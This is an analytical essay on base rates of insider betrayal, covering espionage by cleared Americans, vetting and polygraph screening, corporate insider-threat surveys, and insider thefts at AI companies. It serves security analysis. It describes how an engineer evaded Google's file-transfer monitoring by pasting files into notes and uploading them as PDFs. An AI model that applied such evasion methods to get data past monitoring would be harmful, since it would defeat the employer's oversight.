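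Excluding foreigners would still leave much of the risk. In the Cato study, people born in the United States committed 44 percent of the offenses other than arms cases, and they made up 65 of the 276 people who spied for China. Nowrasteh concludes that the government should keep excluding individuals who pose a threat, but that the harm from espionage is too small to justify a general ban on travel and immigration from China.

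## What vetting and monitoring do to the rate

The known rate of about 1 in 2.8 million a year comes from people whom the government investigated before trusting them. If vetting keeps the rate that low, an employer who checks little more than references should expect a much higher one. If vetting makes little difference, the rate mostly reflects how rarely people with access want to betray their employer, and it would apply better to employers who do not vet.

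### What denials could achieve

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency carries out about 95 percent of the federal government's background investigations, according to GAO. Officials then use the results to decide whether the person may have access to classified information, a step called adjudication. People who pass remain subject to further checks and can lose their eligibility.

Intelligence agencies deny few of the clearance applications they review. In 2012 the CIA denied 4.9 percent, the National Security Agency 5.7 percent, and the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs spy satellites, 5.9 percent, according to the Federation of American Scientists. These figures leave out people who never applied because they feared being denied.

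Agencies rarely deny a clearance because they find that someone is likely to spy. The Energy Department heard 96 clearance appeals in fiscal year 2017, mainly over dishonesty or criminal conduct, mental conditions, alcohol and illegal drugs, according to ClearanceJobs' *Department of Energy Security Clearance Denials and Appeals 2017 Stats* (2018).

A simple calculation shows how much denials could reduce the rate on their own. Suppose an agency rejects 5 percent of applicants, and the rejected would have been *k* times as likely to betray it as the people it accepts. Accepting everyone would then multiply the rate by

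0.95 + 0.05 × *k*

For denials to have halved the rate, *k* must be 21, and the rejected 5 percent must include just over half of all the future spies who applied. For a tenfold reduction, *k* must be 181, and the rejected must include about 90 percent of the future spies. By comparison, Top Secret holders are only about six times as likely as people with lower clearances to become known spies. Denials might have halved the rate if adjudicators are very good at their job, but a tenfold reduction seems implausible.

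### Removals from nuclear work

Agencies also remove people they have already approved. The longest public record of removals comes from the Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP), which screens the people who handle American nuclear weapons. Candidates undergo a background investigation, a medical evaluation, a review of their personnel file and an interview. An official can later decertify anyone who no longer meets the standards. That person receives written notice within 15 days and stays off nuclear duties while a second official reviews the decision, according to ClearanceJobs' *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) Explained* (2025).

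Abrams (1991) collected the Defense Department's yearly figures for 1975 to 1990 in *Human Reliability and Safety in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons*. The table shows five of those years.

| Year | People in the program | Decertified | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 119,625 | 5,128 | 4.3% |
| 1978 | 116,253 | 5,797 | 5.0% |
| 1983 | 104,772 | 5,085 | 4.9% |
| 1986 | 97,693 | 2,531 | 2.6% |
| 1990 | 66,510 | 1,900 | 2.9% |

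Over all 16 years, the program removed about 66,000 people in 1.65 million person-years, or about 1 in 25 people each year. At the 1980s rate for all clearance holders, the same number of person-years would produce about two known spies. An analyst who counted every removal as a betrayal would overstate the rate by a factor of about 30,000.

The recorded reasons have little to do with betrayal. Drug abuse accounted for 30 percent of removals, mental or physical traits for 20 percent, and courts-martial, convictions or contempt for authority for 16 percent. The rest were for poor attitude, alcohol and negligence. The numbers also depend heavily on policy. Abrams attributes most of the decline in the 1980s to drug testing and the military's 1981 "zero tolerance" rule, which reduced drug use.

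Abrams's conclusion that at least 1,900 unstable people were in the nuclear forces at any one time doesn't follow from the 1,900 removals in 1990, because those removals were spread over a year. If unstable people served for an average of six months before removal, about 950 of those eventually removed would be on duty at a given moment. Nobody knows how many others the program missed. One was Shyam Drizpaul, a technician on a missile submarine who killed three people and then himself in January 1990. Investigators learned afterwards that he was known to drink heavily, carry an unregistered handgun and claim to be a trained assassin, but nobody had told his superiors.

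The Energy Department's Human Reliability Program (HRP) covers people with access to nuclear devices and certain nuclear materials. They have a psychological interview at each recertification and a psychological test every third year, according to the Department of Energy's *What Is the HRP?*. Under the program's rule in the Federal Register (2004), immediate removal is "an interim, precautionary action", but in practice it can last for years. Federal agents who transport nuclear weapons waited on paid leave with no deadline for a decision, according to the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Procurement Administration and Human Reliability Program Revocations* (2016).

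That inspection does not give a yearly removal rate, and neither does an earlier audit, the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Management Controls over Selected Aspects* (2009). That audit describes action against six guards at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, for using anabolic steroids. An anonymous tip exposed them, because the program's drug tests did not cover steroids. Published data from similar programs are no substitute for a removal rate. *Analysis of Human Reliability Program Data* (Chirayath, 2024) covers years of results from civilian nuclear plants and transportation agencies, but those results are from drug and alcohol tests.

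Removals could still lower the rate of betrayal. A program that removes 4 percent of its members each year will remove about a third of its original members within ten years. If people who later spy tend to drink, break rules or resent their employer first, some of them will lose access before they spy. But such removals would probably not have stopped Ben-Ami Kadish, the Army engineer who gave documents to Israel out of sympathy and took no payment.

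### The missing comparison group

Measuring the effect of vetting directly would require a comparison group of unvetted people with access to the same secrets. No government would deliberately create one, and the experiment would have to be impractically large. If vetting halved the known rate, from 1 in 1.4 million to 1 in 2.8 million a year, researchers would need about 64 million person-years in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. That would mean, for example, giving 4 million unvetted people access to secrets for 16 years.

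All 138 cleared spies on Herbig's list had passed vetting by definition, since the list can only contain people who got a clearance. This would be true even if adjudicators had rejected 99 of every 100 future spies, so it is not evidence that vetting fails to screen them out.

*Seven Science-Based Commandments for Understanding and Countering Insider Threats*, an article based largely on PERSEREC's research, states that of more than 200 convicted spies, all but Ana Montes appear to have joined the government without malicious intentions. The article infers that the others passed their initial vetting "correctly" and only later developed the debts, grievances or divided loyalties that led them to spy.

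Most known spies seem to have turned after they were hired, though "all but one" is too strong. Marta Velazquez had agreed to work for Cuba years before the first government job that Herbig describes, and many people on Herbig's list never worked for the government. An investigator cannot discover an intention that does not yet exist, so initial vetting can keep out people who would turn after hiring only indirectly, by rejecting applicants with traits that make betrayal more likely.

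The small number of planted spies may be an effect of vetting. Glenn Shriver, whom Chinese intelligence paid to apply for government jobs, never obtained a clearance. Without background checks, a foreign service could send one recruit after another, and the rate would depend much less on the loyalty of ordinary employees and more on how many recruits the service was willing to pay. The record of cleared Americans is little help in estimating how often this would happen.

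Differences between clearance levels do not settle the question either. Top Secret holders go through the most thorough vetting but have the highest known rate. Vetting may still lower their rate, because they also have more valuable material to sell and foreign services pursue them harder. The gap suggests that differences in vetting matter less than differences in access.

Noonan (2018) complains in *Spy the Lie*, a review of research on malicious insiders, that the field has "no ground truth", meaning no reliable record of who is and is not a malicious insider. Any estimate of the effect of vetting is therefore a judgment. Without vetting, a rate a few times higher would be unsurprising in a workforce with the same access, provided that no foreign service tried to plant people in it. A rate hundreds of times higher would mean that vetting stops nearly all future spies, which is hard to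 believe because so many spies had no plan to spy when they joined.

### Why a good test flags mostly loyal people

Vetting could also catch people who are already spying, but there are very few to find. An average of about 1.4 cleared people a year are known to have started spying between 1990 and 2015. If each was active for about three years, about four were spying at any time among 4 million cleared people, or one in a million.

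A test that gives the right answer 99 percent of the time, for spies and loyal people alike, would probably catch all four spies, but it would also flag 1 percent of everyone else, or about 40,000 people. Only about one in 10,000 of the people flagged would be a spy. For half of the flagged people to be spies, the test could wrongly flag only one loyal person in a million.

A US National Academies committee worked through a similar example for the polygraph in *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (National Research Council, 2003). It imagined 10,000 employees of security agencies, 10 of them spies, and a test with an accuracy index of 0.90, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The committee thought real polygraphs were highly unlikely to reach 0.90 in screening.

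If examiners set the threshold to catch eight of the ten spies, the test would also fail about 1,600 loyal employees, so more than 99 percent of those who failed would be innocent. A more lenient threshold would fail fewer loyal employees but miss most of the spies, and about 95 percent of those who failed would still be innocent.

The committee's example also favors the polygraph by assuming that one employee in 1,000 is a spy. The table compares how the imaginary 99 percent test and the committee's test, set to catch 80 percent of spies, would perform if the government gave each test to 4 million people. The second and third rows use the plausible range for the detection fraction, 10 to 50 percent.

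| Active spies among 4 million | Basis | Loyal people flagged per spy caught, 99% test | Loyal people flagged per spy caught, committee's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Known spies only | 10,000 | 200,000 |
| 8 | Half of spies detected | 5,000 | 100,000 |
| 40 | A tenth of spies detected | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| 4,000 | Committee's assumption | 10 | 200 |

The middle rows assume that undiscovered spies last no longer than known ones. Undiscovered spies probably last longer, so the true ratios may be somewhat lower, but they would still be very high.

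The same test is much more useful once investigators have a suspect. The committee considered a weaker polygraph with an accuracy index of 0.80, set to catch half of the guilty. Someone who fails it has an 81 percent chance of being guilty if half of the people tested are guilty, but only a 0.4 percent chance if one in 1,000 is. This is one reason sources inside foreign services are valuable to spy hunters. If a defector reveals that there is one spy in an office of 100 people, the 99 percent test will typically flag the spy and one innocent colleague.

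Running several tests in sequence can also reduce false alarms. A second 99 percent test would cut the 40,000 false alarms to 400, and a third would cut them to four, but only if the tests' errors are independent. An innocent employee who fails one polygraph because of nerves may well fail the next.

Defenders of the polygraph can argue that it is useful even if it doesn't identify spies. Testing may deter some people and lead others to confess because they believe the machine works, according to the National Academies' news release *Polygraph Testing Too Flawed for Security Screening* (2002). The committee thought that several agencies, including the Energy Department, seemed to use lenient thresholds that identify few people as deceptive. Such a program catches few spies directly, but it could still lower the rate of malicious insiders if employees think it catches many.

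Deterrence is hard to measure, and screening has drawbacks. Loyal specialists may leave or never apply, and managers may relax other precautions because everyone has passed. According to the executive summary of the National Research Council's report, the committee also found no sign that any agency using screening questions had clear and stable criteria for judging the answers. An examinee asked a vague question about unauthorized disclosure may not know whether a careless remark to a spouse counts.

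### Psychological screening

Psychological tests are another way to look for future spies. Baweja, McGrath and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Utility of Expanding Psychological Screening to Prevent Insider Attacks*, considered whether the Defense Department should test all applicants. They reviewed the unclassified literature and interviewed nine experts by telephone, eight of them clinical psychologists.

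The literature links insider attacks to narcissism, psychopathy, manipulativeness, anger and poor social skills. But few studies have psychological data on malicious insiders, and those that do often assess people only after the attack. Much of the evidence comes from individual cases, which cannot show how many loyal employees have the same traits. Suppose 5 percent of cleared people are markedly narcissistic. Even if all four active spies were among them, only one narcissist in 50,000 would be a spy.

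Applicants also have a strong reason to hide their problems. Some questionnaires include scales that detect implausibly favorable answers, and the researchers recommend using them. These scales can identify someone who is being deceptive, but many honest people also exaggerate their virtues when they want a job.

Baweja and colleagues concluded that testing every applicant would be premature. All nine experts wanted the department to test more applicants, but not every applicant. The researchers recommended starting with the most sensitive positions and testing employees again when a supervisor or colleague reports a concern. They also suggested studying the link between personality and lesser misconduct at work, which is common enough to measure. That would be more practical than trying to predict espionage, but a test that predicts absenteeism or bullying may not predict spying.

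*Seven Science-Based Commandments* gives the same warning about computer models. It sets roughly 200 convicted spies against more than 20 million people who have held clearances since the Second World War, or about 1 in 100,000, and concludes that such rare events cannot support a valid predictive model. (This is a share of everyone ever cleared, so it looks much higher than the yearly rates.)

### From five-year checks to continuous vetting

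For decades the government reinvestigated people with Top Secret clearances every five years and relied mainly on self-reporting in between. Some convicted spies said they had treated each interval as an opportunity, according to *Seven Science-Based Commandments*. A few stepped up their spying and planned to leave before the next investigation.

The government is replacing this system with continuous vetting, in which computers check records for signs of trouble throughout a person's career. Records of arrests, travel and finances can be useful. The change is part of Trusted Workforce 2.0, a set of reforms that began in March 2018. In December 2025 GAO described two systems in use. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency enrolls people from the Defense Department and other agencies in Mirador, and ODNI offers agencies the Continuous Evaluation System.

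These systems should detect an arrest or a sudden debt much sooner than a five-year review would. They are less likely to detect an employee who has no money problems and spies out of sympathy for another country. The problem of the 40,000 false alarms applies here too, because most people who get into debt or trouble with the police never betray anyone.

ODNI requires agencies to report how many continuous vetting alerts they receive, but an alert, like a removal, does not establish that a betrayal occurred. The alert counts may also be unreliable, as were most of the clearance statistics that GAO checked.

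Continuous vetting is too recent to have affected the known rates much. Herbig's list covers espionage that began between 1947 and 2015, before the reforms. Even with an up-to-date list, confirming a decline would take a long time. At the old pace, about 14 cleared people would begin spying in a decade and eventually become known. If continuous vetting halved that number, researchers would have only about a 60 percent chance of seeing seven or fewer cases, few enough to rule out chance with reasonable confidence. They would also have to wait years after the decade ended for the authorities to discover people who began spying late in it.

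Better monitoring can also raise the share of spies discovered, so the known rate could rise while betrayal becomes less common. If continuous vetting reduced the true rate by 30 percent but raised the share of spies discovered from 25 to 50 percent, the known rate would rise by 40 percent.

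## What case collections and company surveys show about ordinary employees

Research on clearances lacks an unvetted comparison group. Employees of private companies are the closest substitute, since most employers check only references and perhaps criminal records, although what these employees can steal is mostly money, customer lists and designs. Published figures for their rate of betrayal go as high as 1 in 50 employees, and one can calculate a rate as low as 1 in 2 million a year. The figures differ mainly because the sources count different acts and find their cases in different ways, not because the workforces are very different.

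### Court cases in the CERT collection

A betrayal enters CERT's collection only if the employer discovers it and goes to the police or a court instead of accepting a quiet resignation, the case leaves a public record, and somebody at Carnegie Mellon finds that record. Nobody knows what share of betrayals meets all these conditions.

The rule for including cases has also varied. CERT, a division of the Software Engineering Institute, once described a collection in which every insider had been found guilty in a US court. The statistics in the institute's *Malicious Insiders by Motive, Collusion, Recruitment, and Disgruntlement* (2019) come mainly from federal criminal courts and leave out cases that ended in a dismissal or settlement. Another presentation from the institute, *Insider Threats Involving Supply Chain Risk* (2019), describes cases that mostly led to criminal or civil action. It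 warns that the figures do not represent insiders who escaped detection.

Both presentations sort cases into fraud, sabotage, theft of intellectual property and misuse, which covers other deliberate abuses of access. They leave out espionage, which the older collection included. The first joint study with the Secret Service had about 150 cases, and by 2012 the collection had more than 700. The groups in the 2019 statistics on collusion add up to about 1,100 malicious insiders.

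These totals don't give a rate of insider crime, because they depend on how many people Carnegie Mellon hired to read court records. With twice as many readers, CERT might have found twice as many cases. It was adding about 64 cases a year across all its categories, while police made more than 10,000 arrests for embezzlement alone in every year of the 2010s, according to the FBI's national estimates. About 140 million people work in the United States, so 11 years of collecting covers roughly 1.5 billion person-years, and 700 cases comes to 1 in 2.2 million a year. That figure is close to the known rate of espionage among cleared Americans since 1990, but only by coincidence.

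### What shares among cases can establish

The collection is more useful for studying how caught insiders behave. Of the roughly 1,100 in the 2019 statistics, 62 percent acted alone as far as the record shows. About 21 percent worked with someone outside the organization and 11.5 percent with at least one other insider, and some did both. Outsiders had recruited or induced 14 percent of the total. A rule that two people must approve every copy of a sensitive file could fail against the 11.5 percent who worked with another insider, because the accomplice could give the second approval. The share among all insiders, caught or not, could be higher or lower, because conspirators can cover for each other but can also give each other away.

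Only 51 of the insiders, or 4.6 percent, showed signs of being disgruntled, and 34 of those committed sabotage. By comparison, disgruntlement motivated 30 percent of American spies since 1990. Fraudsters may well be less resentful than spies, but some of the difference probably comes from what court files contain, because a prosecutor who can show where the money went has little reason to describe the defendant's feelings about a manager.

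The cases also show that counting only employees makes the denominator too small. In the Software Engineering Institute's figures, 20 percent of the insiders belonged to "trusted business partners", such as contractors and outside firms with access. If everyone else in the collection was an employee, dividing all cases by the number of employees would overstate the rate among employees by about a quarter. One of these insiders was a subcontractor at an energy management facility. After a dispute, the subcontractor's employer disabled access to its premises, but nobody ended the access at the client's site. The subcontractor broke the glass over an emergency power button there and shut down computers that regulated the exchange of electricity between power grids.

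CERT's researchers have reported that many insiders who steal intellectual property take at least some of it within 30 days of leaving. *Understanding Insider Risk* (Osterritter, 2022) describes a research scientist who downloaded 38,000 documents, worth $400 million, before joining a competitor. It also describes a computer engineer who took medical leave, claiming to have tuberculosis and meningitis, and found a job with a foreign firm. Back at work, the engineer downloaded more than 200 technical documents unrelated to the job and carried two large bags of papers past the security cameras. The engineer resigned the next day, then returned to download more, and was stopped by a random search at an airport.

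Leaving a job provides both a motive and a last chance to steal, so the link between departure and theft is probably real. But employers also look harder at people who leave. Verizon's *2026 DBIR* (2026), the telecommunications company's yearly analysis of data breaches, recommends reviewing the recent activity of anyone with sensitive access who resigns, and reports that this check has caught numerous breaches. An engineer who copies the same files in the third year of an eight-year job leaves similar traces, but nobody may read them. Departing employees therefore make up a larger share of caught thieves than of all thieves.

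Even if most thefts are by employees who are leaving, a typical departing employee can still pose little risk. Suppose 1,500 people leave a company of 10,000 each year, and one of them steals designs. Only one in 1,500 departing employees is then a thief, even though nobody else at the company steals.

### A rate from the Ponemon survey

The Ponemon Institute's survey looks more promising because it gives incident counts for organizations whose size is at least roughly known. In the 2026 edition, the average organization had 6.3 malicious incidents in a year, and headcounts ranged from under 500 to more than 75,000.

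Ponemon Institute's *2022 Cost of Insider Threats Global Report* breaks down its sample by company size, from fewer than 500 staff (16 percent of companies) to more than 75,000 (6 percent). Taking the middle of each band, and assuming 100,000 for the largest, gives an average of about 15,000 employees per company. If the 2026 sample was similar, its malicious incidents come to 6.3 per 15,000 employees, or about 1 in 2,400 a year. This rate depends heavily on the size of the few largest companies. If they averaged 200,000 staff, it would be 1 in 3,300.

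Either figure is around a thousand times the known rate of espionage. Some of that gap is surely real, because far more people have the chance to steal from a till than to sell a war plan. But there are several reasons not to treat 1 in 2,400 as a rate of betrayal.

The most obvious one is that Ponemon recruited only organizations that had experienced "one or more material incidents" caused by insiders, which was true of all 278 in the 2022 edition. DTEX's *Insider Risk Costs Hit $19.5M USD Per Year* (2026), a press release from the sponsor, describes the 354 organizations in the newest edition in the same way. The averages therefore leave out companies that had no such incidents, which would have lowered them.

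The effect of this selection depends on how many companies go a year without an insider incident. Osterritter charts results from a long-running American cybercrime survey that CERT helped conduct. Between 2004 and 2017, the share of organizations with an insider incident ranged from 34 to 55 percent. If about half of all organizations have no incident in a given year, including them would halve Ponemon's rate to about 1 in 5,000. Leaving them out is a serious design flaw, but it cannot explain a thousandfold gap.

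The relation between incidents and company size is more troubling. In the 2026 edition, organizations with fewer than 500 staff spent an average of $8.9 million a year on insider incidents, and those with more than 75,000 spent $28.4 million. The average incident cost about $770,000. If that cost was the same at every size, the smallest organizations had about 12 incidents each a year and the largest about 37. If a quarter of the incidents were malicious at every size, there was at least one malicious incident a year per 170 employees in the smallest organizations and at most one per 8,200 in the largest.

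Small companies report fifty times as many incidents per employee as large ones, probably because a security team reports roughly as many incidents as it has time to investigate, whatever the size of the workforce. The difference does not mean that small companies' employees are fifty times as likely to be malicious. The small companies' reported costs are also hard to believe, at more than $17,800 per employee every year.

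### What Ponemon counts as malicious

In the 2022 edition, 74 percent of respondents reported that malicious insiders had emailed sensitive data to outside parties, the most common act listed. The list also includes using unauthorized storage devices and logging in outside usual hours, which might be a warning sign but is not itself a betrayal.

On another question in the same survey, only 23 percent of respondents said their organizations' incidents had involved a malicious insider taking sensitive content such as regulated data or intellectual property. If so, 74 percent could hardly have had malicious insiders emailing sensitive data out of the company. Respondents may have treated the first question as a list of things insiders do in general.

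If 23 percent of companies had one theft of sensitive content each, and the average company had 15,000 employees, the rate for theft alone would be roughly 1 in 65,000 employees a year. It would be higher if some companies had several thefts, and lower if companies with no insider incidents were included. The 23 percent is also a share of respondents rather than companies, and Ponemon interviewed several people at most companies. Even so, narrowing the offence from "malicious incident" to "theft of sensitive content" lowers the rate by a factor of 27, much more than correcting for the selection of companies does.

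Costs also indicate that most of what the 2026 insider survey calls malicious incidents are far smaller than a serious breach. Malicious incidents in the survey cost an average of $742,125 each. IBM's yearly study of data breaches, for which Ponemon also gathers the data, found an average of about $4.9 million for breaches by malicious insiders, according to ASIS International's *Global Data Breach Costs Drop*.

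Ponemon warns in its 2022 edition that readers cannot apply margins of error or confidence intervals, because the sampling was not scientific, and that the sample probably leans toward companies with mature security programs. Such companies discover more of their incidents. To get annual costs, Ponemon scaled up interviewees' estimates for four weeks. The limitations section gives the number of participating companies as 159, but the rest of the report gives it as 278.

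The survey is also a poor guide to trends. The Ponemon Institute's founder notes in *Lessons Learned from the 2026 Global Cost of Insider Risks* (2026) that the number of incidents in the study rose from 3,269 in the 2018 edition to 7,490 in the latest. The number of organizations also rose, from 156 to 354, so the average stayed at about 21 incidents each. The institute's *The Security Risk Organizations Should Not Ignore* (2025) gives 7,868 incidents at 349 organizations for the previous edition, or 22.5 each. By these totals, incidents per organization fell slightly in the latest edition. Ponemon nevertheless describes their frequency as increasing, because the share of companies with more than 20 incidents rose from 57 to 68 percent.

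The average numbers of negligent, malicious and credential-theft incidents in the latest edition add up to 25.4 per organization, but the total implies 21. Using the total and the 27 percent malicious share instead of the published average would change the rate of betrayal only slightly, from 1 in 2,400 to 1 in 2,600.

### "One in 50" and other survey headlines

In 2016 Imperva, a company that sells data security products, announced that one in every 50 employees is a malicious insider. BetaNews' *One in 50 employees could be a malicious insider* repeated the claim, along with the finding that 36 percent of surveyed companies had suffered a security incident involving malicious insiders in the past year.

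The two findings are hard to reconcile. If one in 50 employees is a malicious insider, a company with 1,000 employees has 20. If 36 percent of companies had at least one incident in the year, the Poisson formula gives an average of about 0.45 incidents per company, so each of the 20 would cause a discovered incident about once every 45 years. Either nearly all of them go undetected for an entire career, or most of them are not malicious.

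A likely explanation is that "malicious insider" was defined broadly. BetaNews's examples include people who "meant to do no harm", such as an employee who forgot to log out and so allowed someone else to delete company files. More than one in 50 employees would probably meet that definition.

The 36 percent is the better starting point, but converting it to a rate per employee requires assuming a company size. With 1,000 employees per company, it implies 1 incident per 2,200 employees a year. The rate is 1 in 560 with 250 employees and 1 in 22,000 with 10,000. The cybercrime survey that Osterritter cites gives similar results by the same method. Its range of 34 to 55 percent implies between 1 in 2,400 and 1 in 1,250 for companies of 1,000 people. However, Osterritter's definition of insider threat includes unintentional harm, so some of the survey's incidents may have been accidents.

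Mimecast's *The State of Human Risk 2026* is a newer survey from another security vendor. It improves on Ponemon's design by not requiring participants to have had an insider incident. Mimecast surveyed 2,500 IT or IT security decision-makers at organizations with between 250 and more than 10,000 employees. Of these organizations, 42 percent reported an increase in malicious insider threats over the past year, and 42 percent reported an increase in negligent incidents.

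The share of companies reporting an increase in incidents doesn't measure how many incidents occurred. Suppose that at each of 42 companies out of 100, malicious incidents rose from one to two and negligent ones rose from 50 to 60. The share of companies reporting an increase would be 42 percent for both types, but only 3 percent of the incidents at those 42 companies would be malicious.

Mimecast's own staff have misreported the 42% figure. Rowinski (2026), in *The state of human risk in 2026*, an article on the company's website, states that malicious incidents "now account for 42% of all insider events". The figure is actually the share of organizations that reported a rise in malicious insider threats. The company's press release, *42% of Organizations Report Rise in Malicious Insider Threats Over Past Year* (2026), uses it correctly at first, but then describes the same result as a rise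 in "concerns", which can increase without any rise in incidents.

Mimecast gives one count, an average of six insider-driven incidents a month from all causes. That is 72 a year, almost three times Ponemon's average, even though Mimecast's sample was not selected for incidents. Respondents estimated that such an incident would cost $13.1 million, which Mimecast multiplied out to an annual exposure of $943.2 million per organization, 48 times Ponemon's figure for the average organization. At that level, an organization with 10,000 employees would lose about $94,000 per employee every year. Survey answers that can differ this much are not a sound basis for a rate.

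### Why a share of breaches is not a rate per person

Breach reports collect incidents instead of surveying companies. The 2026 edition of Verizon's report covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches, in which data is known to have reached someone unauthorized. Insiders played a part in 12 percent of them, a figure that includes honest mistakes. Employee errors account for 1,750 breaches and deliberate misuse of access for 766.

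Convenience was the motive in 60 percent of the misuse breaches. An employee might, for example, email company files to a personal account to work from home, which most employers would not call a betrayal. Financial motives account for 33 percent, and espionage and grudges for 4 percent each. If these shares hold for all 766 breaches, about 300 had a motive other than convenience, a little over 1 percent of the total.

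Cases in which employees broke the rules for convenience are hard to classify under any definition. The employees knew they were breaking the rules, so a strict test of knowing misuse includes them, and a copy of a valuable file in a personal mailbox is dangerous whatever the employee intended. But including these cases more than doubles the count, and they are weak evidence of how often employees turn against their employer.

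The 766 breaches cannot give a rate because nobody knows how many people work for all the organizations that might have appeared in the data. Almost a hundred contributors, including forensics firms, insurers and police forces, send Verizon the cases they happen to handle. Verizon also classifies former employees as external, so a dismissed administrator who logs in with an old password counts as an outsider.

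Shares can also mislead because one category's share falls when another category grows. According to the executive summary of Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), misuse fell from 8 percent of breaches in the 2024 edition to 3 percent in the 2026 edition, while "system intrusion", a category of more complex attacks that includes much ransomware, rose from 36 to 61 percent. Suppose the earlier edition had 1,000 breaches, including 80 cases of misuse and 360 intrusions. If only intrusions increased, until they made up 61 percent of the total, there would be about 1,640 breaches, and the same 80 cases of misuse would be about 5 percent of them. Growth in intrusions could therefore account for more than half of the decline in misuse's share. Verizon adds that changes in its contributors explain some of the decline.

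Comparisons between industries have the same problem. Insiders took part in 22 percent of breaches in education and 5 percent in manufacturing. Multiplying these shares by the number of breaches in each industry gives about 275 breaches involving insiders in education and 136 in manufacturing. Much of the difference in percentages therefore comes from the larger number of outside attacks on manufacturers.

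The 2026 edition of IBM's report, *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge*, is even less useful for estimating a base rate, because all 602 organizations it studied had suffered data breaches. Its average cost of a breach by a malicious insider could help an employer decide how much to spend on prevention, but the employer would need another source to estimate how likely such a breach is.

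### Counts with a real denominator

The software company NetClean, one of Verizon's contributors, comes close to providing both the number of offenders and the size of the workforce they came from. Its product runs on almost 270,000 work computers, and about 1 employee in 500 had used one to view "high-risk compromising materials", such as extremist or exploitative content. That is roughly 540 people, detected by software rather than recalled by managers. Verizon's concern is that such people could be blackmailed. But viewing the material does not betray the employer's secrets, and the figure can't be read as a yearly rate because no period is stated.

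Embezzlement arrests provide a broader estimate. There are more than 10,000 a year among about 140 million workers, a rate of at least 1 in 14,000. Embezzlers are similar to malicious insiders because they take something the owner entrusted to them. Most of what they took was presumably cash or goods, and many were probably shop or office workers with no access to valuable data. Employers also handle many thefts without calling the police, so the arrest rate underestimates total embezzlement.

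Registers of staff fraud could avoid that last problem. Cifas, a British fraud-prevention body, runs a database in which member organizations record employees they have caught committing fraud, whether or not a court convicts them. Dividing new entries by the members' combined workforce would give a rate for a defined group of employers. The analyst would first have to remove job applicants who lied and were never hired, because the register can include them even though they never had access. Members would also need to file cases consistently, because otherwise a bank that records every dishonest cashier would look worse than one that lets them resign without filing a case.

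The usual evidence that departing staff take data is what people admit in surveys. *What's Yours Is Mine* (2013), a survey Ponemon conducted for the security company Symantec, found that half of the employees who had left or lost a job in the past year had kept confidential company data. Forty percent planned to use such data in their new jobs. If half of departing employees keep confidential data, then in a company that loses a tenth of its staff each year, 1 employee in 20 would leave with such data annually.

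Symantec sold software to prevent employees from taking data, so it had an interest in a high figure, and "confidential data" can be anything from a chip design to an old slide deck. Former employees may also have kept files without thinking about it. But unlike all the other sources, admissions include people whom no employer ever caught. The gap between 1 in 20 and 1 in 65,000 could include a great deal of petty taking that never becomes an incident.

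For deliberate theft or fraud that an employer discovers, a rate between about 1 in 65,000 and 1 in 2,400 a year seems reasonable. The estimate from embezzlement arrests falls inside that range, which is somewhat reassuring, though the lower end covers only theft of sensitive content and the upper end includes many trivial events. The range is roughly 40 to 1,200 times the known rate of espionage among cleared Americans. That gap does not measure the effect of vetting, because Herbig's list leaves out clearance holders who embezzle from the office or take a contractor's customer list to a rival. Cleared people may therefore commit ordinary workplace crimes far more often than they spy.

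| Source | Offence counted | Implied yearly rate | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERT | Insider crimes in public court cases | 1 in 2.2 million | Depends on how many cases the collectors find |
| Ponemon Institute, 2022 | Theft of sensitive content | About 1 in 65,000 | Assumes one theft per affected company |
| FBI arrest estimates | Embezzlement | At least 1 in 14,000 | Mostly cash and goods; many cases never reach the police |
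| Ponemon Institute, 2026 | All malicious incidents | 1 in 2,400 | Only organizations with an incident; minor events count |
| Imperva, in BetaNews | Companies with a malicious incident | 1 in 2,200 | Assumes 1,000 staff; may include carelessness |
| Osterritter | Companies with any insider incident | 1 in 2,400 to 1 in 1,250 | Assumes 1,000 staff; may include accidents |
| NetClean, in Verizon | Viewing compromising material at work | 1 in 500, no period given | Misconduct without betrayal |
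| Imperva, in BetaNews | Employees labeled malicious | 1 in 50, not yearly | Includes careless staff |
| Symantec | Leavers who kept confidential data | 1 in 20 | Assumes a tenth of staff leave; includes trivial files |
| Mimecast | Companies reporting more malicious threats | None | Measures change, not level |
| Verizon | Misuse as a share of breaches | None | No headcount; moves with outside attacks |
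| IBM | Cost of breaches | None | Every organization had a breach |

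## Known thefts and leaks by trusted people at AI companies

Surveys of ordinary employers group AI developers with banks, shops and hospitals, so the direct evidence about AI companies is a short list of court cases, company statements and news reports. A jury has convicted one engineer of stealing AI secrets from Google, and people at several other developers have been accused of theft, leaking or sabotage. None of these cases establishes that an employee stole the weights of a closed frontier model (one of the most capable models of its time, whose developer keeps the weights private).

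### Linwei Ding and Google's chip designs

Linwei Ding joined Google in May 2019 as a software engineer and worked on software that helps graphics chips run efficiently in its AI data centers. According to the US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024), he uploaded confidential files to a personal account from May 21, 2022, until May 2, 2023. Google monitored file transfers, so Ding copied their contents into the Notes app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded those.

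Soon after the uploads began, a Chinese startup called Rongshu offered him the job of chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month. He was in China from October 2022 to March 2023, where he took part in meetings to raise money for Rongshu. By the end of May 2023 he had founded his own company, Zhisuan. He later sent its chat group a document explaining that they only had to "replicate and upgrade" Google's computing platform.

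Google noticed nothing until December 2, 2023, when Ding uploaded more files to a second personal account. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his work and had no intention of leaving, and he signed an affidavit saying he had deleted everything. He did not mention the earlier uploads. Six days after signing the affidavit, he booked a one-way flight to Beijing for January 7.

On December 29, three days after Ding resigned, Google learned that he had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing as Zhisuan's chief executive. Its staff then searched the logs of his network activity and found the older uploads, which had begun 19 months earlier. Security footage also showed that a colleague had scanned Ding's badge at the entrance earlier that month, while Ding was in China, to make it look as if he was at work. If Ding had raised money more discreetly, he might well have boarded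 his flight before Google searched his network history.

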